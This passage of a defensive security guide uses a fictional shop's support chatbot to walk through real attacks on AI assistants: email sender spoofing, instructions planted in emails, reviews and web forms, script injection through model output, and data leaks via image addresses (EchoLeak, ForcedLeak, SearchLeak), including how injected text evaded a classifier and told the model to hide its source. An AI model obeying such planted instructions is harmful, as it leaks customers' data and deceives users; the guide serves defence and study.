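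The Maine listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days (just over six weeks) later. The Decoder puts the duration at nearly seven weeks, and Whittaker calls the abuse "months-long" while citing the same April date. Tangermann reports that the flaw was several months old, based on Telegram messages that 404 Media had seen. The best-documented start is 17 April, but that date comes from Meta, which may have missed earlier cases.

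The date the attacks ended is less certain. Meta stated in its letter that it disabled the tool on 31 May, removed the faulty code and cancelled the outstanding reset links. The Next Web reports that more users lost access on 2 June and that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Android Authority cites developers who believed Meta had removed only the support button and left the server behind it open. Meta also required every potentially affected owner to go through a new security check, which may explain some of the later lockouts.

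### Was the model at fault?

In its letter, Meta blames "a separate code path" and maintains that the AI tool worked as intended. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, and faults Meta for connecting a support bot to a function that could hand over an account in one step. Schneier, a security researcher, blames the model. He expects other tricks to replace this one, doubts that anyone can block the whole class of them, and concludes that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for the job.

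The evidence suggests that the missing check caused this incident. The attackers didn't disguise their request or override any instructions, and a plain web form with the same bug would have sent the same link. Meta's planned fix is also ordinary code, which will compare the addresses before any reset begins. But it is generous to say that the recovery tool "worked as intended", since it gave accounts to strangers and the check behind it was part of the same product.

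Schneier's argument is strongest when the model decides who owns an account, because some form of persuasion will eventually work. If code makes the decision, an attacker who convinces the model still gets nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C giving a similar warning, that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

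Companies would still need a check if they replaced the chatbot with people. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that attackers manipulate human support staff too. Some owners also no longer have the email address on file, so there is nothing to compare. Malwarebytes reports that attackers apparently used their targets' own pictures to make fake videos of them and get past Instagram's additional identity checks.

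### Email as proof of identity

Many support chatbots answer email as well as chat, and email has no login. De Ceukelaire tested such systems, and companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards for what he found. His article with Ayoub explains how these attacks work, but it doesn't say how many systems he tested, so readers can't tell from it how common the flaws are.

The simplest attack uses an email's "From" field, which the sender fills in. Some chatbots looked up the account that matched the address in that field and acted as if its owner had written. De Ceukelaire could enter a customer's address, copy himself on the email, and receive the reply with the customer's data.

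Mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain it names, but the check helps only if the chatbot uses the same address. An email can name two senders. In one attack, the mail server checked the attacker's address, while the chatbot looked up the victim's and sent the answer to an address in another field, which also belonged to the attacker.

A single address can cause the same problem, because the email standard allows comments inside an address and mail systems ignore them. De Ceukelaire gave his own address with the victim's inside a comment. Mail still reached him, so he passed the identity check as himself. The chatbot then put the whole string in a request to the company's server, which treated the comment as a second email address and returned the victim's profile. Larkfield can avoid this by converting the address to an account number once, right after the check, and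 using only that number from then on.

Even a perfect sender check proves only which mailbox a message came from. An attacker can pose as Larkfield's support desk and email Ana with an instruction to the chatbot in the subject line. If Ana is on holiday, her automatic reply repeats the subject and goes to the real support address. The chatbot then receives the attacker's instruction in an email that did come from Ana's mailbox.

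Many chatbots will also email a transcript of the conversation. An attacker can write a fraudulent message in the chat and have the transcript sent to a victim from the company's support address. Larkfield should send transcripts only to the logged-in customer's registered address.

A chatbot that reads a shared support inbox can also expose the company's own accounts. De Ceukelaire sent one such chatbot an instruction about the next email from a social network, then requested a password reset for the company's account there. When the reset code arrived, the chatbot passed it to him. Larkfield should have reset codes sent to an inbox the chatbot can't read.

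### Guessing codes through several channels

Some chatbots ask for a one-time code sent to the customer's registered email address, and block anyone who guesses wrong too often. In one case, De Ceukelaire added a comment to the email address, and the chatbot treated it as a new address and allowed three more guesses. Three guesses at a six-digit code have a three-in-a-million chance of success. An attacker who can reset the limit 100,000 times has a 30 percent chance of guessing the code, provided it stays the same.

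Even where the chatbot limited failed attempts, an attacker might be able to keep guessing through the company's automated telephone line, because a new call might start a new count. Some telephone systems also accept the caller's number as proof of identity, although callers can forge it. Others ask for facts such as the last four digits of a US social security number. Those digits have only 10,000 possible combinations, and the testers took over an account by trying them. Larkfield should keep one count of failed attempts per account across chat, email and telephone, and cancel the code when they reach the limit.

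### A service agent that emailed out its records

The attacks on identity use one customer's access, but an agent with broad access of its own can leak everyone's data at once. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity tested an agent modelled on one built by the consultancy McKinsey. Microsoft had shown McKinsey's agent in a video promoting Copilot Studio, its software for building agents. The agent read customers' emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right employee.

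Zenity built a smaller replica and connected it to Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Any email to the agent's inbox started it. Sharbat sent one that claimed to correct the agent's instructions and told it to reply to an outside address with the contents of an internal file. The agent sent the whole file, about ten rows that matched employees with the accounts they handled. A second email asked for customer records, and the agent sent dozens, again without any employee having to click or approve anything.

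Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, released a fix on 24 April and paid $8,000. The emails no longer worked after the fix, but Zenity, which sells protection for such agents, concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter for injected instructions and that other wordings could get past it. Zenity never attacked McKinsey's own agent, so the test doesn't show that McKinsey lost data. The test does show that the agent could write to anyone, although its job was to forward requests to employees, and a filter doesn't correct that design fault. A list of permitted recipients, enforced by the mail tool, would have kept the records inside the company however the attacker phrased the email.

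### Checking every tool call

Larkfield's server should treat a tool call as a request and decide for itself whether to carry it out. Let *u* be the account logged in to the session, *a* the action, *r* the record it concerns and *x* the remaining arguments, such as an amount. The server runs the call only if

$$\mathrm{owner}(r)=u\ \ \text{and}\ \ x\in X_{a,r}\ \ \text{and}\ \ \big(a\notin R\ \ \text{or}\ \ \mathrm{confirmed}(u,a,r,x)\big)$$

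where $X_{a,r}$ is the set of values that the shop's rules allow for this action and record, and *R* is the set of risky actions. The model proposes *a*, *r* and *x*. It has no influence on *u*, so no conversation can turn one customer into another.

The value of *u* comes from the login. The server finds Ana's account from the session identifier that her browser sends with each message, and the server adds the account to the tool call. One of OpenAI's example tools fetches account details "for a given user ID", which is safe only if the server supplies the ID or checks it against the session.

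If a plugin company runs the chatbot, its servers can't normally see Larkfield's sessions. Larkfield can issue a signed token that names the account and expires after a few minutes, and the plugin company returns it with each tool call. Emails have no session, so the chatbot should answer them with general information and a link to log in.

The server should check permission on every call, not just at the start, because the conversation may move to another order or Ana's session may expire. Ordinary code should do this check rather than stricter instructions to the model, because attacks on the notification tool that Kaya and colleagues tested often succeeded despite such instructions.

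Restricting the arguments limits what an attacker can gain from a misled model. The server can give the model temporary references to Ana's own orders and accept nothing else. These references work like Hardy's capabilities, because the model can't refer to an order that Ana has no right to see. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a system that lacked such limits and used a special offer's number as part of a file path. They uploaded invented offer data as a profile picture and gave the path to that file as the offer number. The agent accepted the contents as a real offer.

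Actions that are hard to undo need confirmation through a channel that was on file before the conversation began. The server fills in a fixed message template with the exact change from the pending request, and the customer approves it on the company's site. The confirmation code or link never passes through the chat. Each approval should work only once and only for those details. A change of email address needs approval from the old address, because otherwise an attacker could change the address first and then approve everything else from the new one.

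If Ana has lost access to the old address, Larkfield can notify every other contact on file, wait a few days and have staff check her identity. The delay will annoy some honest customers, but it is justified for a shop account with saved addresses and payment cards.

Confirmation also covers a case that the ownership check misses. Suppose an attacker posts a review containing an instruction to cancel the customer's latest order, and the chatbot reads it while Ana is logged in. The order is hers, so the ownership check passes, but she never asked to cancel it. A confirmation message lets her refuse. Larkfield should reserve these messages for risky changes, because customers who have to confirm every lookup will soon approve the messages without reading them.

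### One refund under two designs

Ana paid $90 by card for a Tern stove. A fraudster who knows her email address and order number emails support with her address in the "From" field. The fraudster claims the stove is faulty and asks for the refund to go to a new card.

| Decision | Weak design | Sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The address in the "From" field | The account logged in to the site |
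| Which order? | Any number in the message | One of that account's own orders |
| Is a refund due? | The model judges from the conversation | The returns record shows that the stove came back |
| How much? | The amount the model supplies | The price paid, less earlier refunds |
| Where does the money go? | The card named in the message | The card that paid for the order |
| Who confirms? | Nobody, or whoever replies to the email | Ana, through a contact already on file |

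Under the weak design, the model finds a real order and a plausible complaint, so it calls the refund tool with the order number, $90 and the new card. Larkfield's server pays because its own account with the payment company has permission to make refunds, which makes the server the confused deputy.

Under the sound design, the fraudster gets general advice about returns and a link to log in. Even a fraudster who has stolen Ana's password would gain little, because the returns record doesn't list a stove and any refund would go to Ana's card.

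When Ana herself returns a faulty stove, she can still ask for a refund in her own words instead of filling in a form. The model identifies the order and requests the refund, but it has no control over the payment. The server calculates the amount, and once Ana confirms it, the money goes back to her card.

### What a human approver sees

Some refunds need judgement. If Ana reports that her parcel never arrived, there is no return to check, so Larkfield may ask an employee to approve the payment. Employee approval helps only if the employee sees what is really happening, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found several ways to prevent that.

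An email can contain a formatted version and a plain-text version of the same message, and the two do not have to match. An employee may see a polite request in the formatted version while the model reads instructions in the plain-text one. Transparent text can also hide instructions from the employee, but not the model, within a single version. An attacker's server can also return one image to the employee and a different one to the model.

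Another attack forged the approval. Email programs put a symbol at the start of each quoted line, and one support console displayed lines marked this way as separate messages from whoever the quotation named. The attacker typed a fake earlier exchange in this format, including a reply in which support agreed to a refund. The agent treated the reply as an internal approval and issued a $4,200 refund.

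Larkfield should build the approval screen from its own records: the order, the courier's tracking data, the amount, the card and any earlier claims by the same account. The screen should show Ana's explanation separately, labelled as the customer's statement, in the same plain text that the model received. The model's summary can save the employee time, but it can't be the only thing on the screen because an attacker may have influenced it.

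The employee should record the decision in the refund system under their own login, and the server should never accept an approval from the text of a conversation. Each approval should cover only the order, amount and card shown on the employee's screen. If the model later requests a different amount, the server refuses and the employee has to review the new request.

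## Turning model output into a web page

The model outputs its answer to Ana's question as text, which Larkfield's software then has to add to a web page. Suppose the model writes "The Tern takes \*\*screw-top\*\* canisters." The text arrives a few characters at a time, and a script in Ana's browser joins the pieces. A Markdown parser turns the asterisks into HTML tags for bold type. The script then inserts the HTML into the page, often by assigning it to a property called innerHTML, and the browser displays the word in bold.

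Markdown permits raw HTML, and many parsers pass it through unchanged, so the browser handles tags in the model's text the same way as tags the parser created. Browsers don't run a script element inserted through innerHTML, but they do run code attached to other elements, such as an image's onerror handler, which runs if the file fails to load. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) warns against displaying answers this way for that reason. A Markdown link's address can also contain code that runs when someone clicks the link.

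Modern web frameworks normally display inserted text as plain text, even if it contains HTML. But chat messages need formatting, so developers use shortcuts that insert raw HTML. The documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, lists these shortcuts for three frameworks and advises developers to sanitize the HTML before inserting it.

OWASP calls the general flaw improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to another component without enough checking. OWASP distinguishes it from overreliance, where people believe a wrong answer. A completely accurate answer about the Tern can still contain a script. The same flaw occurs when software puts model output into a database query, a file path or an email template.

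Model output is untrustworthy even when the visitor means no harm and the model answers correctly. A blogger might ask how to embed a Larkfield product box on her site. The correct answer is a piece of HTML, which a badly built chat window would run instead of displaying as text. A customer might ask what other buyers think of a stove, and the model might accurately quote a review that contains code. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user.

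### Whose browser runs the script

A visitor who gets the chatbot to produce a script in their own chat gains almost nothing, because the browser's developer tools already let them run any script there. An operator should still fix the flaw, since it shows that the page doesn't sanitize the chatbot's answers.

A chatbot can be attacked when someone else can supply the user's question. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Copilot's search page took a question from a link's address and submitted it automatically, so one click sent the attacker's instructions under the victim's login. If Larkfield lets links fill in the chat box, the customer should have to press "send".

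Stored conversations are more dangerous because staff open them. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack on Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The attack took one message of about 400 characters. The message began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then told the chatbot to format its answer as HTML and end with an image from an address that didn't exist. When the image failed to load, attached code sent the browser's session cookies, which a site uses to recognize a logged-in user, to another server.

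Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history. An attacker could then ask for a human agent, and the code would run again in the agent's browser when the agent opened the chat. With the agent's cookie, the attacker could log in to the support system without a password and perhaps read other customers' conversations.

Cybernews says that login is possible but doesn't report trying it. It also suggests that an attacker might run system commands or install a backdoor, but it attempted neither. A script in a browser tab would normally need another flaw to do either. Lenovo confirmed and fixed the XSS flaw. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) dates the disclosure to August 2025.

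Transcripts sent by email can carry scripts too. *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records such a flaw in version 2.3 of the commercial Oct8ne chatbot. The entry doesn't mention a language model. Larkfield has to clean the customer's messages as well as the chatbot's answers before it displays a transcript.

A planted review can also run a script in another customer's browser. PortSwigger's *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs* is an exercise set in a practice shop, where a customer called Carlos often asks the chatbot about a leather jacket. The attacker posts a review containing HTML on the jacket's product page. The product page converts the HTML to harmless text, but the chat window does not.

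At first, the model flagged a crude test as unusual and didn't repeat a review that contained only the harmful HTML. In the review that worked, the attacker began with a fake verdict from a security scanner, described the HTML as something printed on the product, and insisted on an exact quotation. When Carlos asked about the jacket, the answer included a small frame that loaded his account page and submitted the form to delete his account. The shop accepted the request because it came from Carlos's logged-in browser, so the attacker didn't need his cookie.

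PortSwigger notes that the model's replies vary and that students may have to rephrase the review. Because of this variation, an operator can't conclude from a few failed attacks that its chatbot is safe.

The stored conversation is usually the most serious case, because a support agent's account has access to many customers' records and the attacker can ask for an agent at any time. The review attack depends on the model repeating the code, but it can affect everyone who asks about the product.

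### From a chat answer to an administrator's account

Quarkslab, a security company, combined a flaw like Lenovo's with several others while testing a customer's live system. To keep the customer anonymous, it demonstrates them on a replica, an invented medical assistant called FailMed AI. The attack started from an ordinary user's account:

1. The service set no limit on the number of messages, so the testers could send a large batch automatically. The replies revealed that the page displayed images written in Markdown.
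2. The testers asked a yes-or-no question about their health and told the chatbot to add a frame containing a script. The page ran the script, because it had no adequate CSP.
3. The script could read the session cookie. The server hadn't set HttpOnly, an option that hides a cookie from scripts.
4. Each conversation had a predictable address, and the server sent the conversation to any logged-in user who requested it, without checking who owned it.
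5. The attacker sent the address to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, the script sent the administrator's cookie to the attacker, who could then take over the whole platform.

Fixing any one of these faults would have disrupted the attack, but most of these fixes would have left the attacker another way to do harm.

| Correction | What it would have prevented | What would have remained possible |
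|---|---|---|
| Clean the chatbot's answers | Running the script at all | Reading other people's conversations by guessing addresses |
| Add a strict CSP | Running the script in most forms | Displaying false text or a fake login form |
| Hide the cookie with HttpOnly | Copying the cookie | Acting as the administrator while the page is open |
| Check who owns each conversation | Sending the script to another ordinary user | Reaching an administrator who has permission to read every conversation |

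The last row is important for support systems. Agents have to read customers' conversations, so an ownership check wouldn't have protected Lenovo's staff. Quarkslab likewise considers cleaning the model's output the most important fix.

### Escaping and sanitising

Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. For example, `<`, which opens a tag, becomes `&lt;`. For unformatted answers, the script can skip this step and use a browser function that adds the answer as plain text, such as `append`, which the Chrome guide recommends.

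The right form of escaping depends on where the text goes. Escaping `<` makes text safe between two tags, but a link address can contain code without using that character. OWASP therefore recommends a different treatment for each destination, such as HTML encoding for a page and parameterised queries for a database.

Larkfield can have the Markdown parser escape any raw HTML in the model's text and create only its own tags. TanStack's Markdown library does this by default and also removes link addresses that can run code. Escaping raw HTML this way is probably the best choice for a shop's chatbot, because Markdown already provides the paragraphs, lists and links it needs. Larkfield can't escape the whole answer after the Markdown conversion, because Ana would then see the tags instead of bold type.

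Sanitising is useful when the answer needs some HTML. A sanitiser compares every tag and attribute with an allowlist and removes any that are not on it. Nalpas (2026), writing for Google's Chrome team, gives an example that allows four attributes and eight kinds of element, including paragraphs, bold type, images and links.

A sanitiser has to run after the Markdown conversion. The sample code in the Chrome team's 2025 guide runs it before, on the text received so far. A Markdown link contains no HTML tag at that stage, so the sanitiser has no link to inspect, and the safety of the address depends on the parser. Nalpas's code uses a better order, building the answer out of sight, sanitising the resulting HTML and then displaying it.

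Some sanitisers can also return a cleaned string that the browser must parse again. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* explains that DOMPurify, a widely used library, has this weakness when developers use its string output. If the second parse differs from the first, code that passed the sanitiser can become active. Whether HTML is valid also depends on where it is placed. A table cell is valid inside a table but not inside an ordinary block, so a sanitiser that receives only a string has to assume where the text will go.

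Browser makers designed the Sanitizer API to avoid both problems by cleaning HTML as the browser parses it. Safari still didn't support it in September 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *Declarative partial updates* (2026), so operators need DOMPurify as a fallback.

A sanitiser leaves in whatever its allowlist permits. Many allowlists include images and links, which can leak data without any script. Larkfield also has to protect every place where an answer appears. The support agents' console is often a separate program from the chat window, so sanitising answers in one does not protect the other.

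### Showing an answer before it is complete

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, a method called streaming. The software then has to show the beginning before it has the end, and a dangerous tag can arrive in two pieces that are both harmless alone. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are two successive pieces of an answer and *clean* is the sanitiser, then in general

$$\mathrm{clean}(c_1c_2)\neq \mathrm{clean}(c_1)\,\mathrm{clean}(c_2)$$

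where writing two pieces side by side means joining them. The Chrome guide therefore tells developers to check all the text received so far each time a new piece arrives.

Reprocessing the whole answer each time a new piece arrives takes a lot of computation when the answer is long. If an answer arrives in 400 equal pieces, the software processes one piece, then two, then three, and so on up to 400, for a total of 80,200. That is about 200 times as many as if it processed each piece once, which is why a developer might be tempted to check only the newest piece.

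A streaming Markdown parser reduces some of this work by reading each piece once and holding back anything ambiguous, such as an asterisk that could start a list item, italics or bold type. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, says its assistant similarly holds back unfinished Markdown until the element is complete. But a complete element can still be dangerous, so the software needs a sanitiser too.

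Later text can change how the software interprets text already on the screen. For example, some Markdown documents begin with a block of metadata between two marker lines, and the software may display the block as ordinary text until the second marker arrives. TanStack recommends switching off support for these metadata blocks for model output.

If the sanitiser removes anything, the Chrome guide recommends that the page immediately stop displaying the answer. This is cautious, but it could cut off a legitimate answer that contains a code example.

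A check on model output comes too late if the browser renders the output first. Microsoft's Copilot had a safeguard that wrapped HTML in code blocks so that the browser would display it as text, but Varonis found that the safeguard ran only after Copilot had finished writing. While Copilot was still writing, the browser treated an image tag as real HTML and requested the image from an address that contained the title of one of the victim's emails. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has since fixed it.

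Chrome is developing functions that sanitise HTML as it streams into the page. In September 2026, they were available only behind an experimental setting, with a launch planned for Chrome 155. A second set, with "Unsafe" in the names, doesn't sanitise unless the developer supplies a sanitiser. Chrome for Developers uses an unsafe version in its streaming examples, so a developer who copies one into the code for a chat window would get no sanitising. The unsafe versions still don't run script elements by default, but that is much weaker protection than an allowlist.

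### Trusted Types and Content Security Policy

When a page inserts HTML in many places, developers can forget to sanitise it in one of them. Trusted Types, a browser feature, helps them find those places. Once a site turns it on, the browser rejects plain strings at risky points such as innerHTML and accepts only values that have passed through a function the site's developers have approved.

The browser doesn't check what that function does. If it returns the text unchanged, the browser accepts any dangerous HTML in it as trusted. The new streaming functions also need an extra step to work with Trusted Types, because there is no complete string to approve in advance.

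A strict CSP is a second barrier against code that gets into the page anyway. It blocks code written directly into the HTML, including code attached to images and link addresses. Scripts run only if they carry a nonce, a new random value that the server generates for each page. Such a policy on the pages where the attacks ran would have blocked the injected code in the Lenovo, PortSwigger and Quarkslab cases.

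A nonce-based content security policy fails if the nonce is predictable. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* reports that ChatGPT previously used the same nonce for different accounts and networks. A researcher uploaded an HTML file containing a script with that nonce, and the browser ran the script.

Many sites instead list the domains that scripts may come from. An attacker can defeat such a policy if any listed domain will return attacker-chosen text as a script.

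### Features that run the model's HTML on purpose

Some assistants let the model write a small interactive page, such as a calculator, and run it beside the conversation. Sanitising would break the page by removing its scripts, so the operator has to isolate it. The operator can do this with a sandboxed iframe, in which the browser blocks actions such as running scripts and opening windows unless the developer allows them. Serving the iframe from a separate origin also keeps its scripts out of the surrounding page.

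ChatGPT gained such a preview in February 2026. It used two nested sandboxed frames, which were meant to keep the previewed code away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data, and to stop it from contacting outside servers without the user's consent.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for people at higher risk from prompt injection. It limits web access to cached pages, blocks images from the internet and turns off several features that could send data out.

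The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found that popup windows could get around these limits. The frames' permissions allowed popups to open and leave the sandbox. OpenAI had tried to control them by replacing the browser's function for opening windows with one that intercepted the request. But the previewed page could create another frame inside itself, with its own unmodified copy of the function. A popup opened from that frame escaped both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode.

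An attacker could deliver the page through a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, adds that the older desktop app opened popups without a click, so just talking to a malicious custom GPT there could send the whole conversation to an attacker. Other demonstrations used the popup to show a fake update or steer the user to a fake login page.

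OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026 by removing both popup permissions from the outer frame. Check Point retested the method, found that it no longer worked, and published its findings on 5 November. It reported no use by attackers. The repair is stronger than the original control because the browser now enforces the restriction on everything inside the frame, whereas the original relied on JavaScript that covered only one copy of the function.

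Another attack on the preview went further and ran code in the main ChatGPT page. In *Do the Math*, Goyal (2026) describes how researchers at Parameter, a security company, got past several protections in turn.

| Protection | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| The preview had a separate origin | The preview could still send messages to the main page, where a mathematics library accepted them from any sender |
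| A function marked HTML as trusted before insertion | The function returned the attacker's HTML unchanged |
| Browsers ignore script elements inserted through innerHTML | The HTML created a new frame without a sandbox, which took on ChatGPT's own origin |
| The CSP blocked scripts written in the page | The policy allowed scripts from YouTube, and one YouTube address returned the attacker's text as a script |

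The attacker put a graph and an HTML preview in one conversation and shared it through an ordinary ChatGPT share link. The graph loaded the mathematics library, and the preview sent it the messages. In the final version, the attack worked as soon as a logged-in victim opened the link. The researchers' code could then list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to another server.

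OpenAI fixed this flaw on 26 October 2026. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) reports that the company paid a $5,000 reward, which he considers low for such a serious flaw. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two attacks used different flaws in the same component.

Larkfield's chatbot doesn't need to run pages that a model wrote. An operator that does offer previews of such pages should give the preview frame as few permissions as possible and have the main page check the sender of every message it accepts. This includes messages handled by third-party libraries, which may add message listeners without the operator's developers noticing.

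## Data leaks through links and images in answers

An answer can leak private data even after the chat window has removed every script. Most sanitisers let images through, and a browser requests each image as soon as it displays the answer. Whoever runs the image's server can read the full address requested, including any private data in it.

Suppose a stranger's review of the Tern stove contains an instruction to end each answer with a small picture, and to add the customer's delivery address to the picture's web address. Ana is logged in and asks whether the Tern suits a winter trip and when her order will arrive, so the server gives the model both the review and her order record. If the model follows the instruction, the leak takes three steps:

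1. The model answers both questions and adds an image in Markdown. The image's address names the attacker's server and ends with Ana's street and postcode.
2. Ana's browser requests the image.
3. The attacker's server logs the full address, as web servers usually do, and returns a transparent picture one pixel wide.

Ana sees an ordinary answer. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent the leak, because it limits what a page can read from other sites, and the attacker only needs the page to send a request. An image's address can be thousands of characters long, so one request can carry several paragraphs of text.

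Zenity traces the technique to 18 June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing assistant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) reports that researchers had found leaks of this general kind in a dozen products by June 2025.

### Links and name lookups

An attacker can use a link instead of an image. The model writes "Track your parcel" and puts the same private data into the link's address. The data is sent only if Ana clicks, so a link is less reliable for the attacker than an image. But the planted text can also influence the wording around the link, and a customer waiting for a parcel has a reason to click.

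Data can also leave before the browser requests anything. To contact a server, the browser first looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The query ends up at a name server that the domain's owner controls. If an attacker owns the domain and the server's name contains private data, the attacker receives that data with the lookup, even if the request is then blocked. A full name can have at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots, which is enough for a password or a home address but not for a document.

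A CSP normally blocks an image from an unlisted domain before the browser looks up the domain name. However, browsers also look up some names in advance to save time, and a CSP doesn't reliably block those lookups.

### The three ingredients

This kind of leak can happen only when one system combines text from strangers, access to private data, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An operator can stop the attack by removing any one of the three, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

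Larkfield could remove the strangers' text by keeping reviews out of the knowledge base, though that may not be enough, because an order record can include a gift message or delivery note that someone else wrote. It could remove the private data by offering the chatbot only to customers who aren't logged in, but they couldn't ask about their orders. Both changes take away something customers want. Removing the route by which data leaves usually affects customers least, because few people use a support chatbot to look at pictures from other websites.

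Large vendors have mostly kept links and images in answers and tried to restrict where they lead with an allowlist. Four attacks on two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce, got past such lists in different ways. Both products are tools for employees, but they work much like a shop's chatbot. They retrieve text, some of it from outsiders, and display a formatted answer in a browser.

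### EchoLeak and a domain that passed data on

Researchers at Aim Labs showed in January 2025 that an outsider with no access to a company's Copilot could get data out by sending one email to someone who uses it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

Microsoft ran incoming text through a classifier designed to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier did not block the email. The attack also required Copilot to retrieve the email, so they made it long, with many sections that repeated the same instructions under headings on common staff topics, such as onboarding or leave. Once Copilot had split the email into chunks, questions on many different subjects could match one of them.

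The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could see into an address. That could include earlier messages in the conversation and any file or email that Copilot had retrieved. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. Ravia calls it a scope violation, because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it.

Copilot's filter removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it didn't recognise the Markdown form that puts a label in the text and defines the address on a separate line.

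The remaining barrier was the CSP, which permitted images only from listed domains. The list, which Ravia reproduces, has 29 different entries, 11 of which begin with a wildcard that admits every server under a domain. One wildcard covered SharePoint, where any Microsoft customer can have a subdomain. The researchers found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another wildcard covered Teams, Microsoft's chat service, where an address fetched outside content without that condition. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

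The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so the answer didn't list it as a source. The attack was "zero-click" only in the narrow sense that the victim didn't have to click anything or even open the email. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the planted text.

Aim reported the flaw in January and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Ravia adds that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

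### ForcedLeak and an expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies put Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form on their public websites, and each enquiry becomes a record called a lead. Sasi Levi of Noma Security typed instructions into such a form. They took effect only when an employee asked the agent about that lead.

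The planted text, which Willison reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, reads like a short questionnaire. It asks how many leads the company has, what colour red and yellow make, and what the leads' email addresses are, then requests a preview image whose URL includes those addresses. The harmless questions presumably made the rest look like part of an ordinary task.

Salesforce also had a CSP, and the image's domain was on its list of allowed domains. The domain's registration had lapsed, but evidently nobody had removed the domain from the list. Noma bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as calling the result "a trusted exfiltration channel".

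An exact allowlist would have failed in the same way, because the entry was for a single domain that may well have been safe when someone added it and became dangerous when its owner changed. The employee didn't have to click anything here either.

Noma notified Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had deployed patches by 8 September, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce took back control of the domain and began to enforce a list called Trusted URLs, so that agents could no longer send output to other addresses. (The company's statement, as Dataconomy (2025) quotes it, has the patches blocking "trusted URLs", which is almost certainly a slip for untrusted ones.)

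Because of the new control, Dataconomy reports, Salesforce told customers to list every outside address their agents depend on, such as feedback forms and external knowledge bases, or to write it into the agent's instructions. If a customer forgets an address, the agent will presumably lose that link.

Ravia described ForcedLeak to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak. Both attacks use instructions and an image in similar ways, but they required very different fixes. Microsoft had to find which of its own services would fetch external URLs, while Salesforce had to track who owned each domain on its allowlist.

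### SearchLeak and a search engine that fetched images

In SearchLeak, a one-click attack that Varonis published on 15 June 2026, Copilot's safeguard ran too late to stop an image request. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, so Varonis expected filters for suspicious links to let the link through.

The early request still had to comply with the CSP, which allowed images from Bing. Bing's search-by-picture feature fetches an image from a given address to analyse it. The researchers had Copilot put the title of an email into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The victim's browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's. The CSP did not block this second request because it applies only to requests the browser makes. Getting someone else's server to send a request of the attacker's choosing is called server-side request forgery.

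Leaking an email's title can expose a login code, because services often put these codes in the subject line. The report's example is a message with a six-digit security code. Copilot's search could also reach the victim's calendar and files.

Bing was already on the list of trusted domains that Ravia published in 2025. By then Microsoft had seen one trusted domain pass data on, and it might have found the leak through Bing by checking the other listed domains for services that fetch outside addresses. Such a check is difficult at Microsoft because different teams run those services and may add features without knowing that Copilot's policy trusts them. Varonis advises companies to treat any listed domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible leak.

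Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, and administrators had nothing to install, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), mentions no attacks outside the demonstration. It recommends watching for abnormal connections to Bing's image service, but a single request would be easy to miss among a company's ordinary Bing searches.

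### SalesBleed and a filter that misread addresses

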